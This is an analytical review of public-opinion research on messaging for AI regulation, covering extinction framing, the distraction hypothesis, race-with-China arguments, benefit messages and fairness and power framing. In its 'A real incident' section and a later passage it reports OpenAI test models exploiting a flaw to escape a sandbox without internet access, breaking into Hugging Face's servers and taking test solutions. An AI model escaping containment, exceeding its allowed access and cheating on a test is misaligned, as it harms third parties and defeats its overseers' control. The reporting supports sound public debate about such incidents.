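Campaigners can speak plainly about extinction without mentioning it first. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a campaigner from PauseAI, which wants to pause the development of the most powerful systems, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other problems with AI. The group still tries to make extinction its core message to politicians and journalists, but it starts elsewhere with the general public. The first key message in its *Core messaging and talking points*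 is that powerful AI already exists and is transforming society. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* likewise advises people to speak plainly but to start from shared values.

### A survey at Harvard

Few message tests have come from this side of the debate. *An update on the campaign for AI safety dot org* describes an early attempt, in which the founder of the Campaign for AI Safety announced surveys to find out which stories would convince people of the need for a moratorium. More recently, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions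 for another 13.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

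The study had no control group, and many in the audience were already worried enough to attend an evening talk on the subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates afterwards. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second one, the reported average rise is too high. Neither survey asked about any particular law. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the increase to 96% is weak evidence of how a sceptical audience would respond.

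Among the wider public, disbelief is a bigger obstacle. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the same statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Among those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many others thought different threats were more urgent.

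### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics worry that extinction messages might make people care less about harm that AI already does. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, makes a version of this objection in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accusing AI executives of drawing attention to possible future threats when they face questions about current harm. It notes that some of them called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none kept to it.

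Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis, and they designed their three experiments to test it. If it is right, people who read headlines about existential threats should worry less about immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than people in the control group.

In Study 1, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was to cause or be capable of causing each harm. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be. So in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately how likely each harm was to occur within ten years (likelihood) and how significant it would be if it did (impact). In Study 3, in June, 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact.

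The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the existential headlines than in the control group. The P values are corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
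| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, but only one is statistically significant after correction. If anything, reading about one danger of AI seems to have made the others look a little more plausible.

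The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, whose P value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some readers may have found job losses less serious after reading about human extinction. But the effect did not recur in Study 3. The uncorrected P value there, 0.45, implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect among those participants probably lay between −0.2 and +0.4, and a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. However, half the participants in Study 2 were British, and everyone in that study rated only one immediate harm, whereas participants in Study 3 rated several. A smaller effect, or one that occurs only in Britain, remains possible.

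The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers indifferent to present harms. They are less relevant to AlgorithmWatch's complaint, which is about what companies and governments do. Legislators have limited time, so a committee that spends a month on superintelligence might neglect facial recognition even if its members all still care about it. Hoes and Gilardi also measured petition signing and support for AI policies in some of the studies, but their article focuses on beliefs about risk.

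In Study 3, participants in every group rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm and about equal in impact. In an earlier survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts, both groups thought existential risks were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but considerably more damaging (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*). In both studies, people were more skeptical about the likelihood of existential harm than about its severity.

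### A real incident

Campaigners often answer such doubts by appealing to authority. Soares suggests asking sceptics what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't, and ControlAI's statement names the same kinds of people. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, suggests that this doesn't work on everyone. Engagious held two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. A listener who shared AlgorithmWatch's suspicions might wonder why executives kept building something they considered so dangerous.

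In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed the central facts. It had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, after reducing their tendency to refuse such tasks. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in its software and used it to get online. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the attack.

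Engagious's summary also says that the model engaged in deception, whereas OpenAI describes it as cheating on a test. A campaign that promises honesty should respect the difference and be careful with the phrase "loss of control". Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider the incident the first real case of loss of control and that many call it a "warning shot", although the immediate consequences were limited. The models escaped the environment OpenAI had built for them, but people stopped the attack, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased prototype involved. The incident makes it easier to believe that a more capable system could get out of control, but campaigners would still have to explain why that might lead to extinction.

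The dial tests can't show how much the story changed opinions, because Engagious also altered other parts of the script between rounds. It acknowledged that the risk sounds like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanizing instead of saying it makes people dumber, which participants liked better. The summary gives no sample sizes or scores. Even with them, the focus groups could not be used to estimate what conservatives or liberals think in general, because their members are not a random sample of either group. A randomized experiment could compare the incident with the executives' warnings while keeping the rest of the script fixed.

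Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and children, then describing the incident, and finally discussing catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. This order is a compromise between the Seismic Foundation's advice and MIRI's. Extinction messages came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, but their short messages had no such incident to build on.

Awkwardly for MIRI, participants in the first round supported six policies, including safety tests, incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. MIRI's own smaller request is for an "off-switch", meaning international controls that would let governments halt dangerous AI development. If people will accept a switch without hearing about extinction, campaigners may need the full message only to win support for using it. A halt would need further support,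 and Engagious's findings on an international agreement are somewhat encouraging for MIRI. Some conservative men feared that China would face no limits if the United States regulated itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Campaigners can't count on a real incident when they need one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could get a similar sense of a risk by writing a story about their own lives. Participants first described their circumstances, and an AI system used their answers to write an opening in which a disaster or policy change affected them personally. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or ignoring the system's suggestions.

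The first experiment (1,007 people) was about cuts to science funding, which in the story led to a 14-month wait for a specialist doctor. The second (894 people) was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. In both, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the writing tool to write about an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers measured closeness, meaning how concrete and personally relevant the risk felt, and attitudes to the issue. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

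| Topic | Outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| | Attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| | Attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If answers followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 would mean that the average person who wrote about satellites was more supportive than about 71% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding, the figure would be only 56%, even though writing made both risks feel closer by about the same amount.

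Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In that experiment, attitudes changed mainly among participants who knew little about the subject, just as newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates most. But the researchers also asked different attitude questions in the two experiments, which may explain some of the gap.

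Neither experiment was about AI, so they can't show that such a story would win support for AI safety rules, but they make it plausible that people can come to feel close to an unfamiliar risk from technology. The effect on closeness held even among participants with unfavourable views of AI, so distrust of AI need not prevent them from using the tool. Whether their policy views would change probably depends on how settled those views already are. Many people have an opinion about AI and jobs, but fewer may have one about who should be able to shut down an advanced system.

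Extinction would be harder to write about than a satellite failure. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite story (29 of 78 substantive criticisms), and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The story still changed attitudes, but fewer readers might believe a story about a much larger catastrophe. Extinction also leaves no daily life to describe. A writer could instead describe an earlier stage, such as the week when an AI system that its operators can't switch off starts interfering with hospitals and bank payments.

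Such a story would also have to explain how a safety rule could have stopped the disaster. Otherwise, readers have little reason to support the rule, even if they can imagine the disaster in detail. Some participants in the science experiment became so absorbed in their own medical problems that they stopped thinking about funding policy, and some in the satellite experiment said their stories never explained how better security could have prevented the attack.

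## The case for progress and for winning a race with China

Opponents of strict rules warn that the United States could regulate away the benefits of AI and let China take the lead. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told Congress in 2025 that too much regulation would keep citizens from "enjoying the fruits of the AI revolution" and undercut efforts to stay ahead of China (*Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*). He argued that personal computing and the internet succeeded because Congress let them be "born free" in the 1990s.

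The Trump administration puts more weight on the race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* warns that conflicting state laws could cause the country to lose its lead. AI companies have used the argument too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes this testimony, argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 some company leaders were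 calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one because of China.

People can accept part of this case and still want safety rules. Medicines save lives, and most people are still glad that governments test them. Someone who dislikes conflicting state laws could support a single federal law instead. So a message about AI's benefits should reduce support for rules only if it also convinces people that the rules would mean losing those benefits.

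Messages about benefits and messages about China may also appeal to different people. In RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025, people more familiar with AI considered American leadership in it more important, but they were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many people value American leadership because they see opportunities in the technology, and that worry about China leading comes from broader views of China.

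### Messages about benefits

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested one-sentence messages on 1,936 Americans in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. A "social progress" message said that, according to some, AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A "Pandora's box" message said AI "could spell the end of humanity". Some participants read both messages, and a control group read neither. Everyone then rated their support for developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined their answers into an index from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favour).

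Average support was 2.59 after the progress message, 2.41 after the Pandora's box message, 2.55 after both and 2.50 in the control group. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box messages was statistically significant. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they seemed to strengthen a message that matched them. Support was highest (2.70) when the progress message came with images of Siri and an Amazon speaker, and lowest (2.22) when the Pandora's box message came with images of killer machines from films.

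These results are now mainly of historical interest, because only the question about an outright ban concerned regulation and opinion has changed since. Bingaman and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which Democrats viewed AI more positively than Republicans did. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

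Longer messages had clearer effects in an American experiment with 3,165 respondents in May 2024. The researchers wrote two mock news articles of just over 400 words on the same subjects, including health care, jobs and education. One described benefits such as better diagnoses and lessons tailored to each pupil, while the other described risks such as students no longer learning to write. On a seven-point scale, the benefit article made people's expectations of AI 0.40 points more positive, and the risk article made them 0.80 points more negative. The risk article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The benefit article did not significantly lower it, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

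This suggests that companies could make people more hopeful about AI without making them want less regulation. But the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article. The people left in the article groups were therefore probably more attentive than the control group. If attentive people tend to want more regulation, the experiment exaggerated the effect of the risk article and may have hidden a fall in support for regulation caused by the benefit article. The researchers left differences between demographic groups for later studies.

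In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a message about a narrower benefit in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read neither. The table shows how far each message moved the average answer on scales from −100 to 100.

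| Outcome | Benefit message | Harm message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidizing AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The effects on regulation are small for a 200-point scale and about equal in size, although only the harm message's effect was statistically significant. The reported P values imply a margin of error of about 5.6 points for each effect, so the experiment doesn't show that messages about harm change views on regulation more than messages about benefits do. People who read about the benefits still clearly supported regulation on average, scoring about 37, compared with about 42 in the control group.

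The benefit message increased support for subsidies much more, probably because it described energy savings in buildings, which the subsidy would fund. People can support both such a subsidy and strict safety tests. Participants also read that AI could save far more energy, up to 40%, when combined with government efficiency policies and low-carbon power, so the message was not an argument for leaving AI alone. To test Thierer's claim, researchers would need a message explaining how a particular rule would delay or prevent a benefit.

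Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist, which made almost no difference. A company that stands to profit might be less convincing than either.

### Messages about a race

Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation, but the parties disagreed more about competing with other countries.

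In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI race in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which they describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The control group read nothing more, and the other participants read one of three short news articles:

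- A national security official urged the United States to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned of the dangers of an arms race, which could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking spoke of using AI for the good of all people, in an article that also warned of catastrophic war.

Participants then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

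The official's call to stay ahead of China had little effect on either answer. Only the Musk article had a larger effect, reducing agreement with military investment by a reported 27%. This was one of six comparisons, and the Hawking article had no such effect despite its similar warning, so the result is tentative unless a repeat of the experiment confirms it.

The results also don't show that race messages are ineffective, because the control group had already read about an arms race. The experiment measured only what the official's argument added. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about military spending and cooperation, not safety rules for companies.

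People's answers on the two policies were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 overall and only −0.12 among those who read the Musk article, according to the survey's *Appendix C*. Most participants apparently didn't see competing and cooperating as opposites, so we can't infer much from their support for one about which they would give up.

The same difficulty affects polls on the importance of winning. RAND found that 72% of Americans rated US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance, and concluded that the public considers AI a race the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called US leadership extremely or very important. This figure may be lower because Pew offered answers in words instead of a scale from 0 to 10. The share was 54% among Republicans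 and 34% among Democrats, 50% among men and 36% among women, and 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30.

These are differences in baseline support, and a message about China wouldn't necessarily move older Republican men the most. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States* found, in an experiment about the threat from China in general, that the foreign policy views of Democrats and Republicans shifted in parallel, whoever delivered the message. If people respond the same way on AI, the message could increase support among Democrats as much as among Republicans, though Democrats would start from a lower level.

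### When safety might cost the lead

Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same of competing with China. But respondents could rate both as highly important. Other pollsters have made people choose between the two, and got different results depending on how they described the choice.

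The poll *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first, without mentioning China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that gave competition with China as a reason to move fast. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey by the polling firm Change Research that asked 2,702 registered voters a question that included the possible loss of America's lead. Politico's *Poll* (May 2026) did the same with Trump voters, separating supporters of the "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement from the rest.

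| Source | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | Safety by 76% to 12% overall, 80% to 10% among Democrats, 73% to 18% among Republicans and 77% to 10% among independents |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Careful development by about 80% to 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China, or not | A majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for than against, but less support than among Democrats and independents |
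| Politico, May 2026 | Safety even if China develops AI faster, or speed to beat China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters split 42% to 42%; 54% of other Trump voters chose safety |

Mentioning China does not seem to be enough to make people choose speed, since voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development by a wide margin. But that question didn't mention that the United States might lose its lead by being cautious. When Politico's poll included this risk, MAGA voters split evenly. The polls used different questions and samples, so it is unclear how much of the difference the wording caused.

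The change over time is hard to judge for the same reason. In March 2025, Change Research found that majorities in every party supported stricter rules, even if the rules made American companies less competitive globally. The April 2026 question mentioned losing the lead to China, which may sound worse, so the weaker Republican result doesn't prove that Republicans changed their minds.

Politico returned to the subject in September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. These views can be consistent, because someone who thinks China would build the same dangerous systems anyway may see little safety in an American slowdown. A credible plan for restraining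 both countries might persuade such a person more than another warning about extinction.

The largest apparent effect of a race message comes from an undated survey by America's New Majority Project, which divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority". Participants said whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or allow it, then answered again after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits fell from 66% to 50%, while support for rapid development rose from 19% to 33%.

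The true effect could be smaller than measured, because the poll had no control group and people who answer the same question twice may guess that the pollster expects a change. Still, half the participants continued to favour limits after hearing only the argument against them.

After considering the threat, Asian voters were the most likely to support rapid development, at 41%. But their support had risen by only eight points, compared with 14 among all participants, so the message seems to have affected them less.

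### Which rules the race argument threatens

The race argument is a stronger objection to a pause than to a safety test that takes a few weeks. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey in which 1,202 Americans read arguments for and against several rules. One rule would require AI programs that make important decisions, for example in hiring or health care, to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating such programs convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 79% still favoured the test, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

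The arguments in favour convinced more people (77% to 84%), which may explain the result. Because everyone read both sides, the survey can't show how much the opposing arguments reduced support for the test. It does show that many people can find an argument against a rule convincing and still support the rule.

Worry about foreign rivals may even help win support for some government tests of AI. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May. 83% were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could use advanced AI to harm Americans. The next question described a plan Trump was considering to have the government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, which 77% supported and 13% opposed.

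The mention of Trump or the question about adversaries just before it may have raised support by itself. The Maryland survey found even higher Republican support for government tests without either, though it asked about a different kind of AI. A national security argument may be more useful for answering the charge that tests help China than for winning Republican support, which the tests already have.

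Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced technology to other countries, fit the race argument better still, because they aim to slow China instead of American companies. In the March 2025 survey that Swartz describes, majorities across party lines supported slowing China's AI development, and majorities also wanted stricter rules at home. Race messages may increase support for export controls without reducing support for domestic safety tests, but these polls can't show whether they do. To find out, researchers could show a race message to a randomly chosen group, then ask all participants about export controls, safety tests and a pause. If the message reduced support only for the pause, the race argument would be much less useful against regulation than its supporters hope.

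### Whether an international agreement answers the worry

If an agreement also bound China, the US might not have to choose between safety and keeping its lead. Most of the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups favoured such an agreement. Further evidence comes from the Maryland survey, in which a larger sample answered questions about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, and about an international agency to enforce the ban. Support for the treaty was 74%, down from 81% in 2024, even though between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, including that restraint could give enemies an advantage. Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%) supported it almost equally.

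The main obstacle is distrust. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 82% of Republicans, 66% of Democrats and 75% of swing voters. Zhang and Dafoe's participants were somewhat more hopeful in 2018. On average, they put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate at 48% for making AI systems share human values and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

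People who distrust China may still support an agreement if inspectors can catch cheating, since inspections are mainly useful between countries that distrust each other. A campaigner who answers the race argument by promising an agreement should explain how each side would check on the other. An experiment could test whether inspections increase support by describing the same agreement to everyone but mentioning inspections to only half. The most informative participants would be the MAGA voters whom Politico found evenly divided, because they might accept limits on American companies if they believed Chinese companies faced the same limits.

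## The case for fairness and against concentrated power

Some campaigners argue that AI needs rules because it distributes power, wealth and harm unfairly. The civil rights version of this argument focuses on discrimination against marginalized communities. For example, police may rely on software trained on old arrest records and send more patrols to Black neighbourhoods that they already patrolled heavily. In the populist version, AI makes a small elite richer at the expense of workers. Progressives use both versions, and conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, have taken up the populist one.

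### The FrameWorks experiments

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on a long research programme, mostly about the civil rights version. The institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, thinks people see AI as an objective tool, so when it does harm they blame whoever misused it and overlook the data and the companies behind it. It thinks this misunderstanding weakens support for regulation, and it looked for messages that would correct it.

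The study had 8,255 participants. About 100 gave short interviews before and after reading a message, 250 helped to test definitions of AI, and 36 discussed messages in groups of six. The other 7,867, all American adults, took part in three waves of survey experiments.

| Wave | Participants | Messages tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,557 | Six: two definitions of AI, and two metaphors (AI "amplifies" bias, or shreds data and tapes it back together) in two versions each |
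| 2 | 2,931 | Twelve: appeals to fairness, rights, justice and responsibility; visions of a better future and criticisms of the present; explanations of how bad data produce bad results |
| 3 | 3,379 | Fourteen: explanations of AI's place in daily life and of the people behind it; claims that the powerful have rigged the system; calls for control over personal data; metaphors of an echo, an amplifier and data mining |

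Participants read one message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions. A control group answered the questions without reading a message, a design the FrameWorks Institute calls a null control. The researchers combined related answers into scores from 0 to 100. The table shows the effects from the institute's methods supplement, as changes relative to the control group.

| Message | Belief | Change |
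|---|---|---|
| "Garbage in, garbage out" (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0 and −3.2 |
| | Biased AI, including generative AI, causes harm | +2.8 to +7.2 |
| People take part at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4 and −6.2 |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8 (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5 |
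| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0 |
| | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6 (marginal) |

The best evidence for talking about power comes from the echo metaphor, which had a clear effect only when the message added that powerful people have most of the control. The institute tested the amplifier metaphor with and without this point in the same wave, but it published only one set of amplifier results and didn't say which version they came from, so readers can't check whether mentioning power helped there too. The institute also recommends appealing to justice but gives no figure for the effect.

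These are changes in understanding, which are fairly easy to produce. Most of the messages said that biased AI causes real harm, and participants then answered questions about whether it does, so some of the effect may be people repeating what they had just read. The experiments also measured support for policies such as independent audits and a right to sue AI companies, but the institute published no effects on that support, nor any results for its two "rigged system" messages. Even so, the FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, claims that talking about power increases support for regulation. The published evidence for this comes from interviews in which people who had read about power suggested remedies such as stricter rules for the industry.

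The number of tests is another reason for caution. Comparing each of the 32 messages with the control group on just five outcomes would take 160 tests, and the institute doesn't mention correcting for multiple comparisons.

The results are also old. The institute dates the survey waves from July 2022 to March 2023, three years before it published its recommendations, and only one of the 32 messages mentions ChatGPT. Some of these dates are probably wrong, because the institute also says that group discussions in August 2023, after the last wave, shaped messages for the surveys. Even if the last wave took place a year later than stated, most participants would have had far less experience of AI than people have now.

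### Results by party and race

The institute recruited participants to match the country's mix of parties and races, but it published no results by party or race. Those results might not have been informative anyway. If the researchers divided participants equally, about 225 people read each message, including about 90 Republicans and 108 Democrats. Assuming a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between a message's effects on the two parties would have a margin of error of about eight points, which is larger than any effect in the table.

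*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on both divisions. In two experiments, 1,193 people read about an algorithm that helped companies decide whom to interview or courts decide whom to release on bail. Some read that it treated all groups equally, others that it favoured historically privileged groups, and others that it favoured groups that had suffered discrimination. A control group read nothing about how it treated groups.

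Liberals and conservatives, and people of different races, liked algorithms that treated people equally and condemned those that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured disadvantaged groups. For hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as discrimination. For bail, racial minorities and the dominant racial group split in the same way.

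Lima and colleagues also had some participants first read two paragraphs about how society had long discriminated against some groups. This made no difference to opinions of algorithms that favoured those groups. The two experiments had 24 combinations of conditions, and only about 50 people saw each one, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little reason to think that reading a short account of past discrimination would persuade sceptics.

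A demand for equal treatment, such as a rule that companies must check hiring software for bias, therefore probably starts with broad support. The FrameWorks Institute's sample messages go further by mentioning "historically oppressed communities". Lima and colleagues found that people disagree about which groups, if any, society has marginalized, so this language may lead conservatives to argue about that question, even though the rule doesn't depend on the answer.

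The institute also recommends concrete examples, but one of its own seems backwards. The example describes health insurers' software that treats low past spending on care as a sign of high risk and denies Black patients extra care because they are high-risk. Lima and colleagues cite research on the opposite error, in which algorithms underestimate the health risks of racial minorities. If patients spent little because they couldn't afford care, software that estimates need from spending will rate them as healthier than they are. An opponent who knew this research could use the mistake to discredit the rest of the message.

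### A conflict with warnings about loss of control

The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and group discussions, people who had thought AI might one day take over seemed reassured to hear that it has no consciousness. This is one reason for the recommendation, because the institute thinks people with "their existential fears pushed to the background" can concentrate on what they can control.

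MIRI and ControlAI want the public to take those fears seriously. The institute reasonably worries that people who see AI as an unstoppable force may conclude that regulating it is hopeless. But the reassurance depends on a bad inference, since an AI system doesn't have to be conscious to escape human control. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were looking for test solutions, and the break-in happened whether or not they were conscious.

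The recommended reassurance about human involvement, that humans eventually have to interpret AI's results and put them to use, is also outdated. That was a fair description of software that scores loan applications, but AI agents can now carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step.

In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's statement about the incident, the institute's toolkit advised campaigners not to describe AI as having intentions or agency of its own. A campaigner could follow this advice by telling the story of a company that set up a risky test. This version is accurate and supports rules on testing and liability. But it omits that the models found a way out that nobody had planned, which is what alarmed people.

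The institute may already have data on how serious the conflict is. In the first wave, it compared both definitions with the control group and asked how strongly participants supported halting the use and development of AI until companies had completed an independent ethical assessment. If the definitions reduced support for a halt, campaigners worried about loss of control would have good reason to avoid them. But with only about 220 people per message, the institute could detect only a fairly large effect.

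The two camps could still share an argument about power, for example that a few companies are taking risks with everyone's lives without asking anyone. Engagious recommends moving from everyday problems to the OpenAI incident, an order that worked with both conservatives and liberals. A campaigner can't easily assure listeners that humans control AI and then warn them that humans may lose control.

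### The populist version

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, compared the populist claim with several other views of AI in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). The survey included large samples in six mostly Republican states. Participants read quotations from five public figures in random order, without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

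| Speaker | Main claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should cultivate moral discernment and create systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and puts a rich and powerful elite in charge | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
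| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The government should clear away red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Toscano and Stone conclude that sweeping praise of AI has limited appeal, while calls for care, or even condemnation of AI, get much more agreement. Andreessen's statement looks weak, since 31% disagreed with it. Hawley's was far from a majority view, but it had more net agreement (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) than Altman's, which 18% disagreed with. So at most about 24% disagreed with Hawley's statement, and roughly a third or more took neither side.

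Agreement with a quotation, like a high rating for a message, doesn't show that it persuaded anyone, and many of the 60% probably already thought that engineers should have morals. The pope's statement is also much harder to reject than Hawley's. The pope calls for good conduct from developers and doesn't mention a law, so an executive who opposes all regulation could endorse his statement. Testing whether blaming an elite helps or hurts would have required two statements that differed only in that respect.

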